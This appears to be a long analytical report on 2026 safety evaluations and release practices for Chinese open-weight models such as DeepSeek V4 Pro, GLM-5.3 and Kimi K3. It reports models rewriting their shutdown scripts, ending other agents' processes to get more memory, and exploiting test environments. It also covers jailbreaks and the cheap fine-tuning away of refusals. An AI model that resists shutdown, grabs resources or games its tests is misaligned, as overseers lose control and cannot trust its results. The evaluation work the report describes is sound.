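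Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Harder tests or different scoring in the new version could have contributed to the rise, and an index with a threshold can jump when a model moves only slightly past it. The increase therefore does not establish that models became several times more dangerous in a few months. But more capable models would also raise the indices, and the first-quarter report had found no general decline in misuse safeguards that could explain the increase.

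### The November 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed public test of a Chinese open model by a Chinese organisation came out on 25 November 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version of DeepSeek's flagship that the company released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings.

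Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report. Sixteen measured capabilities, 13 measured how the model tended to behave, and seven measured resistance to attack. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of both the best closed and the best open models in all five areas:

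| Area | Findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may help users fix laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but trails the strongest models on difficult reasoning and hazardous compounds |
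| Manipulation | Avoids harmful persuasion much more than the April version, but less than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, but sometimes disabled its own shutdown script |

A model that answers laboratory questions better than a human comparison group might help a trained biologist who is stuck on one step, but these biology results do not show that it could guide someone through every stage of making a weapon.

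Releasing V4 Pro probably posed little marginal risk, since people could already download open models with stronger dangerous capabilities. But Concordia AI warned that lower capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, because V4 Pro's safeguards were weak. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses.

Guardrails around V4 Pro recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model broke safety rules much more often without them, but with them it was at least as safe as the comparable open models. A company that installs V4 Pro on its own servers has to supply its own guardrails to get the better result.

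The tests with and without guardrails correspond fairly well to the hosted service and the bare weights. Concordia AI didn't test altered weights, because it did all its testing through an API, without access to the model's internals. The jailbreak results show that prompting can easily defeat V4 Pro's refusals, but they don't show what the model could do after further training in biology or hacking.

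Concordia AI checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, whether refusals had lowered the capability scores, and whether the model had reached any answers by an unintended route. It found few exact shortcuts, but the model sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia AI thought this behavior deserved continued attention.

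DeepSeek's payment is an obvious reason for suspicion, but the unflattering results suggest that it did not buy a favourable verdict. The small size of the field is a less obvious problem. Three of the report's five authors also wrote the companion framework on open weights with staff of Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models compared. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but as more companies hire the same few organisations, buyers of these models will have more reason to want a second opinion.

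### The shutdown script

Press coverage focused on a loss-of-control test by Concordia AI, which gave V4 Pro a task in a work environment containing a script to shut the model down once it had finished. The model rewrote such scripts to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

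Concordia AI's public summary does not give the number of runs, so the precision of the percentages is hard to judge. If there were 25 relevant runs in each setting, the model rewrote the script ten times without guardrails and three times with them, and luck could explain part of the gap. If there were 250, the counts would be 100 and 30, and luck would be a very poor explanation. Faisal notes that the summary also omits the prompts and the model's permissions. The permissions matter because a model may have been allowed to edit every file in the folder, or it may have had to break a rule to reach the script.

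The model also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 80% of the unguarded runs. It might have treated the script as a puzzle that the testers wanted it to solve, or behaved better than it would in real work. Concordia AI therefore advised caution in interpreting the result, which does not mean that V4 Pro would resist shutdown in 40% of ordinary tasks.

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, an independent safety group in Beijing, had found similar behaviour in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when testers only warned it that it would be stopped, but in between 2% and 2.56% when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In some runs it also ended other agents' processes to get more memory. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety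 gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

The two figures near 40% come from different models and tests, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Fangcun AI's comparison is more informative than either figure alone because it shows how much the result depends on a single instruction. Anyone who runs an open model can add that instruction, including people with no access to DeepSeek's guardrails. Most of them would want to, since an honest company has good reason to want its agents to stop when told. But a criminal running an open model also chooses its instructions, so these tests give little indication of how dangerous the model would be in criminal use.

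### Whether testing moved towards open release

DeepSeek compared R1 with and without its filters in 2025, and Concordia AI did much the same with V4 Pro in 2026. The 2026 testing was better mainly because an outside organisation ran it, included loss of control, adapted its attacks to the model and published results that its client may not have liked.

Testing came earlier for at least one model. Concordia AI's report came out more than three months after V4 Pro's release, but Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. A test before release can at least lead a company to delay or withhold the weights. DeepSeek then published a policy on 3 December for managing the risks of its own models. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek Releases AI Systemic Risk Management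 Policy* (2026, title translated) lists the policy's subjects as cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same risks that Concordia AI had covered.

Openness probably had some influence on the V4 Pro test. Concordia AI warned specifically about open-weight settings with no external guardrails, and its comparison measures how much protection a downloader loses without them. The evidence that openness influenced CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory is weaker, because their new tests mostly follow the growing abilities of models and agents.

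Concordia AI knew that worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning were needed, since its companion framework with Z.ai called for them in the same month that it published its API tests of V4 Pro. The remaining gap is more likely due to cost, because retraining a model as large as V4 Pro takes far more hardware than sending it questions. DeepSeek has that hardware, so it is better placed than an outside evaluator to run the missing test, or it could lend the evaluator the machines. An institute without such help could start with the altered copies of open models that other people have already uploaded, which are also the ones an unskilled attacker would be most likely to use.

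## What foreign tests found in Chinese open models

In September 2026, Anthropic researchers altered the published weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and measured how often the model still refused harmful requests, a test that Concordia AI left out of its study of V4 Pro. By then, government testers in Britain and the United States had measured the hacking skills of several Chinese open models. The best of these trailed the best closed models by months, and their refusals did little to stop anyone who wanted help with an attack.

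### The gap in months

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

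The gap of four to seven months is narrower than the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But the newer figure rests on only two open models, and one of them, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did much worse on the main simulated network than on the short tasks. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

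CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, came to a similar view of GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6 and its general abilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model. In November 2025, CAISI had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but behind the leading American ones.

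In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That is longer than some earlier estimates, so the estimates don't show that the gap is steadily closing. Each group uses its own tests, and a single strong release can change the estimate.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

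The first, ExploitBench, tests how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, or exploits. It uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each stage a model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

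The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models somewhere between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

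One success in ten attempts still matters because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are harder against real companies, where failed attacks can set off alarms and bring in defenders. The simulated network had no alarms or defenders, and the model started with access to it. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

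Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the comparison of the models' skill does not show which one would help a criminal.

The testers called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

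### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the model on 14 August and published scores comparing it with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model available only to vetted organisations. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

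CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had announced in April and released only to selected defenders because of its hacking skills. The detailed figures from both assessments below come from Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a Dutch technology blog:

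| Tester and measure | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: ExploitBench, with partial credit | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI: ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| CAISI: ExploitGym, another test of building exploits | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |
| Anthropic: complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
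| Anthropic: full takeover of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks (Mythos Preview) |

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with Mythos Preview. These findings can both be right, because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American scores, and Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

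The two differences Anthropic reported are small enough to be due to chance. On the first test, the models succeeded in 50 and 56 of 410 attempts (12.2% and 13.7%), and on the second they were only two tasks apart. It is more telling that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, which seems fair, although four successes are not many.

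Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on more realistic work. According to Vonk, one of them had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show what a security expert can do with the model, but a beginner might not know where to point it or whether the result worked.

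### How well the refusals held

Chinese models refused few of the foreign testers' requests. UK AISI reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused short hacking tasks, but that these refusals hardly affected the testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the French safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, and that the model refused none of them. SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on such tasks. CAISI was less harsh and called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

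A model that refuses no biology tasks may still be unable to help make a weapon, since some tasks may be harmless in themselves and some answers may be wrong. Of these foreign tests, only SaferAI's covers biology, and UK AISI warns that its hacking results cannot be used to judge other abilities.

GLM-5.3 refused when asked outright to attack a critical system. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They also found that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk notes, however, that two of the three techniques cannot be tried on Claude through its API, so part of the contrast comes from the difference between open and closed access.

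According to Vonk, Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing time to remove the refusals from the weights. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did just as well on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

A criminal group that already makes money from ransomware can easily afford these costs. Running GLM-5.3 is harder because it needs data-centre hardware, though a group can rent that.

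### What the gap means for marginal risk

The gap in months between closed and open models mainly measures how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose a security team uses a closed model to find a flaw in hospital software in April, the manufacturer issues a fix in June, and the hospital installs it in September. If open models are seven months behind, criminals get a model that can find the flaw in November, when the hospital is already safe. With a four-month gap, they get it in August, and the hospital is exposed for several weeks.

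The gap can be reassuring because defenders get the stronger tools first. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. But the defenders may not have fixed them all before GLM-5.3 came out, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

Even if this gap stays the same, open models become more dangerous every few months because the frontier is improving quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could take full control through 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, when almost no other model could do so even once. Kimi K3 managed none in July. GLM-5.3, announced the following month, produced a complete exploit in about one attempt in eight, sooner than defenders might have expected from Kimi K3's result.

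These estimates also compare what the models can do, not how easily people can access those capabilities. If the safeguards on closed models hold, releasing GLM-5.3 could add considerable risk even though it trails by four months.

Low prices add to the risk too. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also got less far, so each of its runs is worth less to an attacker, but low prices let an attacker try many targets and ignore the failures.

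Sceptics reasonably reply that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

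The lack of known attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but only weak evidence against a slower increase in harm, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used and a criminal running a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that a security consultant told Axios people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. This suggests interest, but doesn't show that anyone has used the model in a successful attack.

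### The testers' interests

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk also points out that Anthropic ended its analysis by asking governments to test the model's successors. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August about open models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI has published some weights but sells its strongest models as closed services.

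CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China. The American government benefits if buyers think Chinese models are weak or unsafe. CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.3 well behind its American rivals, which supports the view that Chinese models are weak.

The results hold up fairly well against these suspicions. Z.ai had an incentive to report a high score for its own model, but the 54.4% it reported on ExploitBench is lower than CAISI's 61.1%. The settings differed, so the gap does not mean much, but CAISI clearly did not mark the model down. Anthropic's result is also awkward for the company, because it puts a cheap rival almost level with a model that Anthropic had treated as exceptional.

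Testers with less at stake also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *China's Open AI "GLM-5.3" More Than Doubles Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026, title translated). The private security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

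Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, but outsiders cannot so easily check the figures for Mythos Preview because Anthropic decides who may use it. Fasano and colleagues' broader judgements also deserve more caution than their counts. They say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", although the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since Z.ai may have added protections that others could then remove.

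### Agreement with Chinese tests

Chinese and foreign testers agree most closely about refusals. CAICT found in 2025 that open coding models often complied with requests for malicious code, and Concordia AI found in November 2026 that adaptive jailbreaks easily defeated V4 Pro's safeguards. These findings are hard to dismiss as foreign propaganda or a closed-model company's marketing, because CAICT answers to a Chinese ministry and DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's test.

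They also broadly agree about V4 Pro's skills. Concordia AI tested the August version and placed it below the best open models in hacking, while UK AISI had found an earlier version weaker than GLM-5.2. PACEbench, a Chinese test, concluded in late 2025 that AI models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That looks out of date after the results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but PACEbench included defences that UK AISI's simulated network lacked, so Kimi K3's one complete attack on that network does not show that it would have passed PACEbench.

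None of the main Chinese safety bodies seems to have publicly responded to the foreign findings on GLM-5.3 or published a full test of the model. Concordia AI included it in its V4 Pro study only for comparison. The closest thing to a response is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November. It asks developers to test models after hostile alteration, much as Anthropic had done with GLM-5.3 two months earlier. Work on the framework began before GLM-5.3 existed, so Anthropic's analysis did not prompt it, though it may have made the work more urgent.

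## How Chinese companies released their models, 2025 to 2026

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing the model's hacking skills. This was apparently the first time a Chinese company had publicly given that reason for holding back weights. Other Chinese companies kept models closed or published weights days after opening a hosted service, but their known reasons were mostly commercial.

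### The commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024, a month before R1's release. CAICT highlighted the prevention of frontier risks as one of the additions in the expanded version of July 2025, which suggests that the original contained little about them. Even the additions did not specifically cover published weights.

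The commitments had little visible effect on releases. A company could test its models as promised and still release the weights the same day. DeepSeek released R1 the month after the commitments and published its safety results eight months later, and in 2025 Z.ai was still releasing models within hours of finishing them.

Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of its own. Several people it spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. That may be true of expensive tests, but the argument is convenient, and Li Zixuan of Z.ai had attributed the company's priorities in 2025 to its need to catch up.

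### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba released the weights of most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed and sold access to it. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an internal disagreement about this in January 2026. The technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Cheung and Wang do not mention misuse in their account of the dispute.

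Alibaba's later behaviour also suggests that it kept Qwen3-Max closed for commercial reasons. By August 2026, a WIRED article that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) counted Qwen3.8-Max among the powerful open-weight models of recent months. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed because the model was dangerous, it would have had more reason to withhold a stronger successor, unless its safeguards had improved a great deal in between.

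ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed throughout. In its newsletter of 15 October 2026, Concordia AI mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance. The department might influence future releases, but it cannot explain the closed-model policy, which began long before the department existed.

Keeping a model closed has safety benefits whatever the company's motive. When the motive is commercial, those benefits last only as long as it does. A company that closes one model to protect its revenue may open the next to win customers.

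### GLM-5.2

Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan on 13 June 2026. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that a day later there were still no weights, model card or independent test results, and the official blog page returned an error. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT License on 16 June.

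The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. With a framework, outsiders would have known which test results, if any, could have stopped the release. Z.ai may still have done safety work. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

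Z.ai had a strong commercial reason to release the weights quickly. The American government had just banned two of Anthropic's models, and The Context describes how Z.ai turned the ban into a selling point for open weights. Users can still be cut off from a hosted version, so a long delay would have weakened that selling point. The three days between the launch of the hosted service and the release of the weights look more like poor coordination than a safety measure.

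### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, notes that the promise alone shook American technology shares. Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

The eleven-day wait had some value for safety because it let the British and American testers publish their first results before the weights came out. But Moonshot does not seem to have given safety as the reason for the wait, and it ended the wait early, which suggests that it was not trying to allow as much time for testing as possible.

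Moonshot had a commercial reason to delay releasing Kimi K3's weights, because until they came out it was the only seller of an expensive new product. According to Yicai's *GLM-5.3 Focuses on Coding and Cybersecurity* (2026, title translated), the model's output was priced at 100 yuan per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), a rise of two to three times on the previous model. But Moonshot had already stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power, and publishing the weights let other firms serve the customers it could not. That could explain the early upload at least as well as safety concerns could.

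### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in two weeks. In the launch post, quoted by WIRED, the company wrote that the model's skills could help defenders find and repair weaknesses but "also create clear dual-use risks".

GLM-5.3 has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai wrote in the model card, the description published with the weights, that as this training expanded, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, so the gain was only partly a surprise. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the unplanned result was that the model also became more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at turning flaws into attacks. This gives the company's explanation some support, because an attacker whose model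 only finds flaws still has difficult work to do.

Z.ai delayed the weights but not the hosted service. According to DoNews' *Zhipu Releases GLM-5.3* (2026, title translated), every Coding Plan subscriber could use the model from the first day, new customers could sign up, and programming tools from several other companies offered early access. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. Phoenix Technology's *Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Goes Live* (2026, title translated) reports that the API opened on 19 August.

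Some press reports nevertheless described a release limited to trusted partners. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai restricted the sensitive features for developing exploits to vetted security partners, which explains most of the confusion. Ordinary subscribers could ask GLM-5.3 to review code during those two weeks, but only through a service that Z.ai controlled.

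### What Z.ai did in the two weeks

Z.ai promised that selected security partners would test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and that the company would "harden" the model. DoNews explains hardening as limiting the model's potential for use in attacks as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. When Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August, Li said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to ITHome's *Zhipu Open-Sources GLM-5.3 Weights* (2026, title translated).

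Neither Li's statement nor the model card reports any results of the hardening. The card describes in detail how Z.ai ran its coding and hacking benchmarks, but it includes no refusal rates and no comparison of the model before and after hardening. Its main hacking scores are the ones Z.ai had already announced on 14 August, so they cannot show whether the hardening made the model less useful to an attacker. CAISI later measured a higher score on one of the same benchmarks, which gives no sign that the model became less useful, though the settings differed. Refusal rates for harmful requests and scores for building exploits, both measured at the start and end of the fortnight, would have settled much of this.

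Z.ai also publicised a large search for security flaws in other people's software. Yicai reports that the company worked with more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University, the security firm QiAnXin and Tencent, and found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. The teams had been doing this work since GLM-5.2, well before the delay. Z.ai has been reporting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that they can be repaired. The exercise did not test how readily GLM-5.3 would help an attacker.

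The fixed date is another reason for doubt. Z.ai named a two-week period before the evaluation was complete, and on 19 August it confirmed that it would release the weights on 28 August. It could have postponed the release if the tests had gone badly, but it does not seem to have told anyone what result would have caused a delay. The two weeks look more like time set aside for repairs than a period for deciding, based on the tests, whether to release the weights.

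### Which protections were in the weights

ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai described: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. The restriction on exploit features became largely ineffective on 28 August, because people could then run the model without going through Z.ai's access programme.

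The trained refusals were the only safeguard that came with the weights, and within about a month Anthropic had shown how cheaply an attacker could remove them. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The release of GLM-5.3-Flash is harder to reconcile with Z.ai's caution. This smaller version has about 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, and many people had tried it under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed what it was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released Flash's weights under the MIT License, apparently while still withholding the larger model's. Z.ai may have judged that Flash needed no delay because smaller models are usually less dangerous, but Flash was the version that later produced a working attack on Chrome in Anthropic's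 tests.

Flash also had more downloads at first. By 2 September it had 441,348, almost five times as many as the full model, according to the Italian technology company noze in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). Other developers had already produced compressed copies of the full model that need less hardware.

### The licence

The licence for the full GLM-5.3 follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it meets both parts of a test:

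- it sells access to models as a service, in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data;
- it and its affiliates had revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The licence exempts companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product for end users, and those that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. A large software company could therefore use GLM-5.3 in a code editor without a review, but a cloud company of the same size would need one before offering the model to its customers.

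The condition's one clear safety advantage is that a review could require the largest hosts, which could offer the model to huge numbers of users, to filter requests and watch for abuse. But those companies already have security staff and reputations to protect. Small hosting firms that don't check their customers need no review, nor does anyone who runs the model privately, and criminals would ignore the licence anyway.

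The condition also has a commercial use. It covers the companies best able to undercut Z.ai's own hosted service, and because Z.ai sets the terms of the review, it has power over whether and when they can start hosting the model. Moonshot had earlier singled out its largest commercial users too, but asked them only to credit Kimi K2. If safety were the only concern, the threshold would probably depend on how many people a host serves or what checks it makes, not on its total revenue. Z.ai may have chosen revenue because it is easy to verify.

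### What the timing can prove

Z.ai's delay was longer than the gaps before it, though not by much:

| Model | Hosted service opened | Weights published | Gap | Safety reason given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 days | None known |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days | Hacking skills |

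Even the last gap is slightly uncertain, because noze dates the GLM-5.3 weights to 25 August. Both dates could be right if Z.ai uploaded the files first and made them public three days later. If the public release was on 25 August, GLM-5.3's gap was the same length as Kimi K3's.

Dates like these show how long a company kept control of a model and how much time outsiders had to test it, but not why the company waited. It might have been testing the weights, trying to remain the only seller for a while, or finishing the documentation. The better evidence for a safety motive at Z.ai is that it named a specific danger, gave security partners early access and promised changes to the model.

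Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before. Concordia AI follows Chinese companies closely, which gives this claim weight. Wagner also thought the delay showed that Chinese practice in managing the risks of open weights was "becoming more sophisticated". That judgement calls for more caution, because Concordia AI published a risk framework with Z.ai three months later and Wagner was speaking before anyone could see what the two-week delay had produced.

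DeepSeek released the August version of V4 Pro one day before Z.ai's announcement and, by Wagner's account, had not publicly delayed it for safety. In Z.ai's own tests, that version scored 83.3% at finding and confirming flaws, barely below GLM-5.3's 84.5%. The two models differed much more at building attacks, so treating them differently was defensible, but the comparison suggests that only one company had changed its judgement and the industry as a whole had not yet done so.

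Z.ai had commercial reasons to wait as well. For two weeks, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it through Z.ai or its partners, and warning that a model is almost too capable to release also advertises it. The company launched a service that scans code for flaws alongside the model. Government pressure may also explain the delay, since the Commerce Ministry had been discussing limits on advanced models with Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance that summer.

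These motives may become harder to tell apart as prices rise. Yicai cites an estimate that the average price of output from Chinese models rose from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. The more a company earns from its hosted service, the more it gains from delaying the release of its weights, and the easier it is to present the delay as caution. Z.ai left GLM-5.3's API price unchanged, which is slight evidence against the idea that it delayed the weights to make more money.

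A two-week delay is modest, even if sincere. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, with no end date. Still, Z.ai's practice had clearly changed from the several hours Li described in 2025. The reason it gave applies specifically to releasing weights, and it did not delay the hosted service, as it would have if it were worried only about what the model could do.

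### Moonshot's limits on hacking

Concordia AI's newsletter of 29 October 2026 mentioned that Moonshot was curbing "cyber offense" in Kimi. People had been downloading Kimi K3 for three months by then, and any new limits would not affect those copies, though Moonshot could train stronger refusals into a later model.

It is unclear whether Moonshot took any measures outside its own service. Limits on that service are still useful, because many attackers would rather pay for an API than rent the hardware for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They also do relatively little harm to Moonshot's business, since honest customers seldom need help with an attack, although security testers sometimes do. The foreign tests in July had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. Those findings may have prompted the change, but the timing alone does not establish that,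 since customers, Chinese officials or Moonshot's own staff could have asked for the same thing.

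## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out conditions for publishing the weights of its future models. If a model matches the best closed models in a dangerous area, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it can show that the remaining risk is well below a red line. DeepSeek's earlier *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* states that the company publicly released all its model weights under the MIT License.

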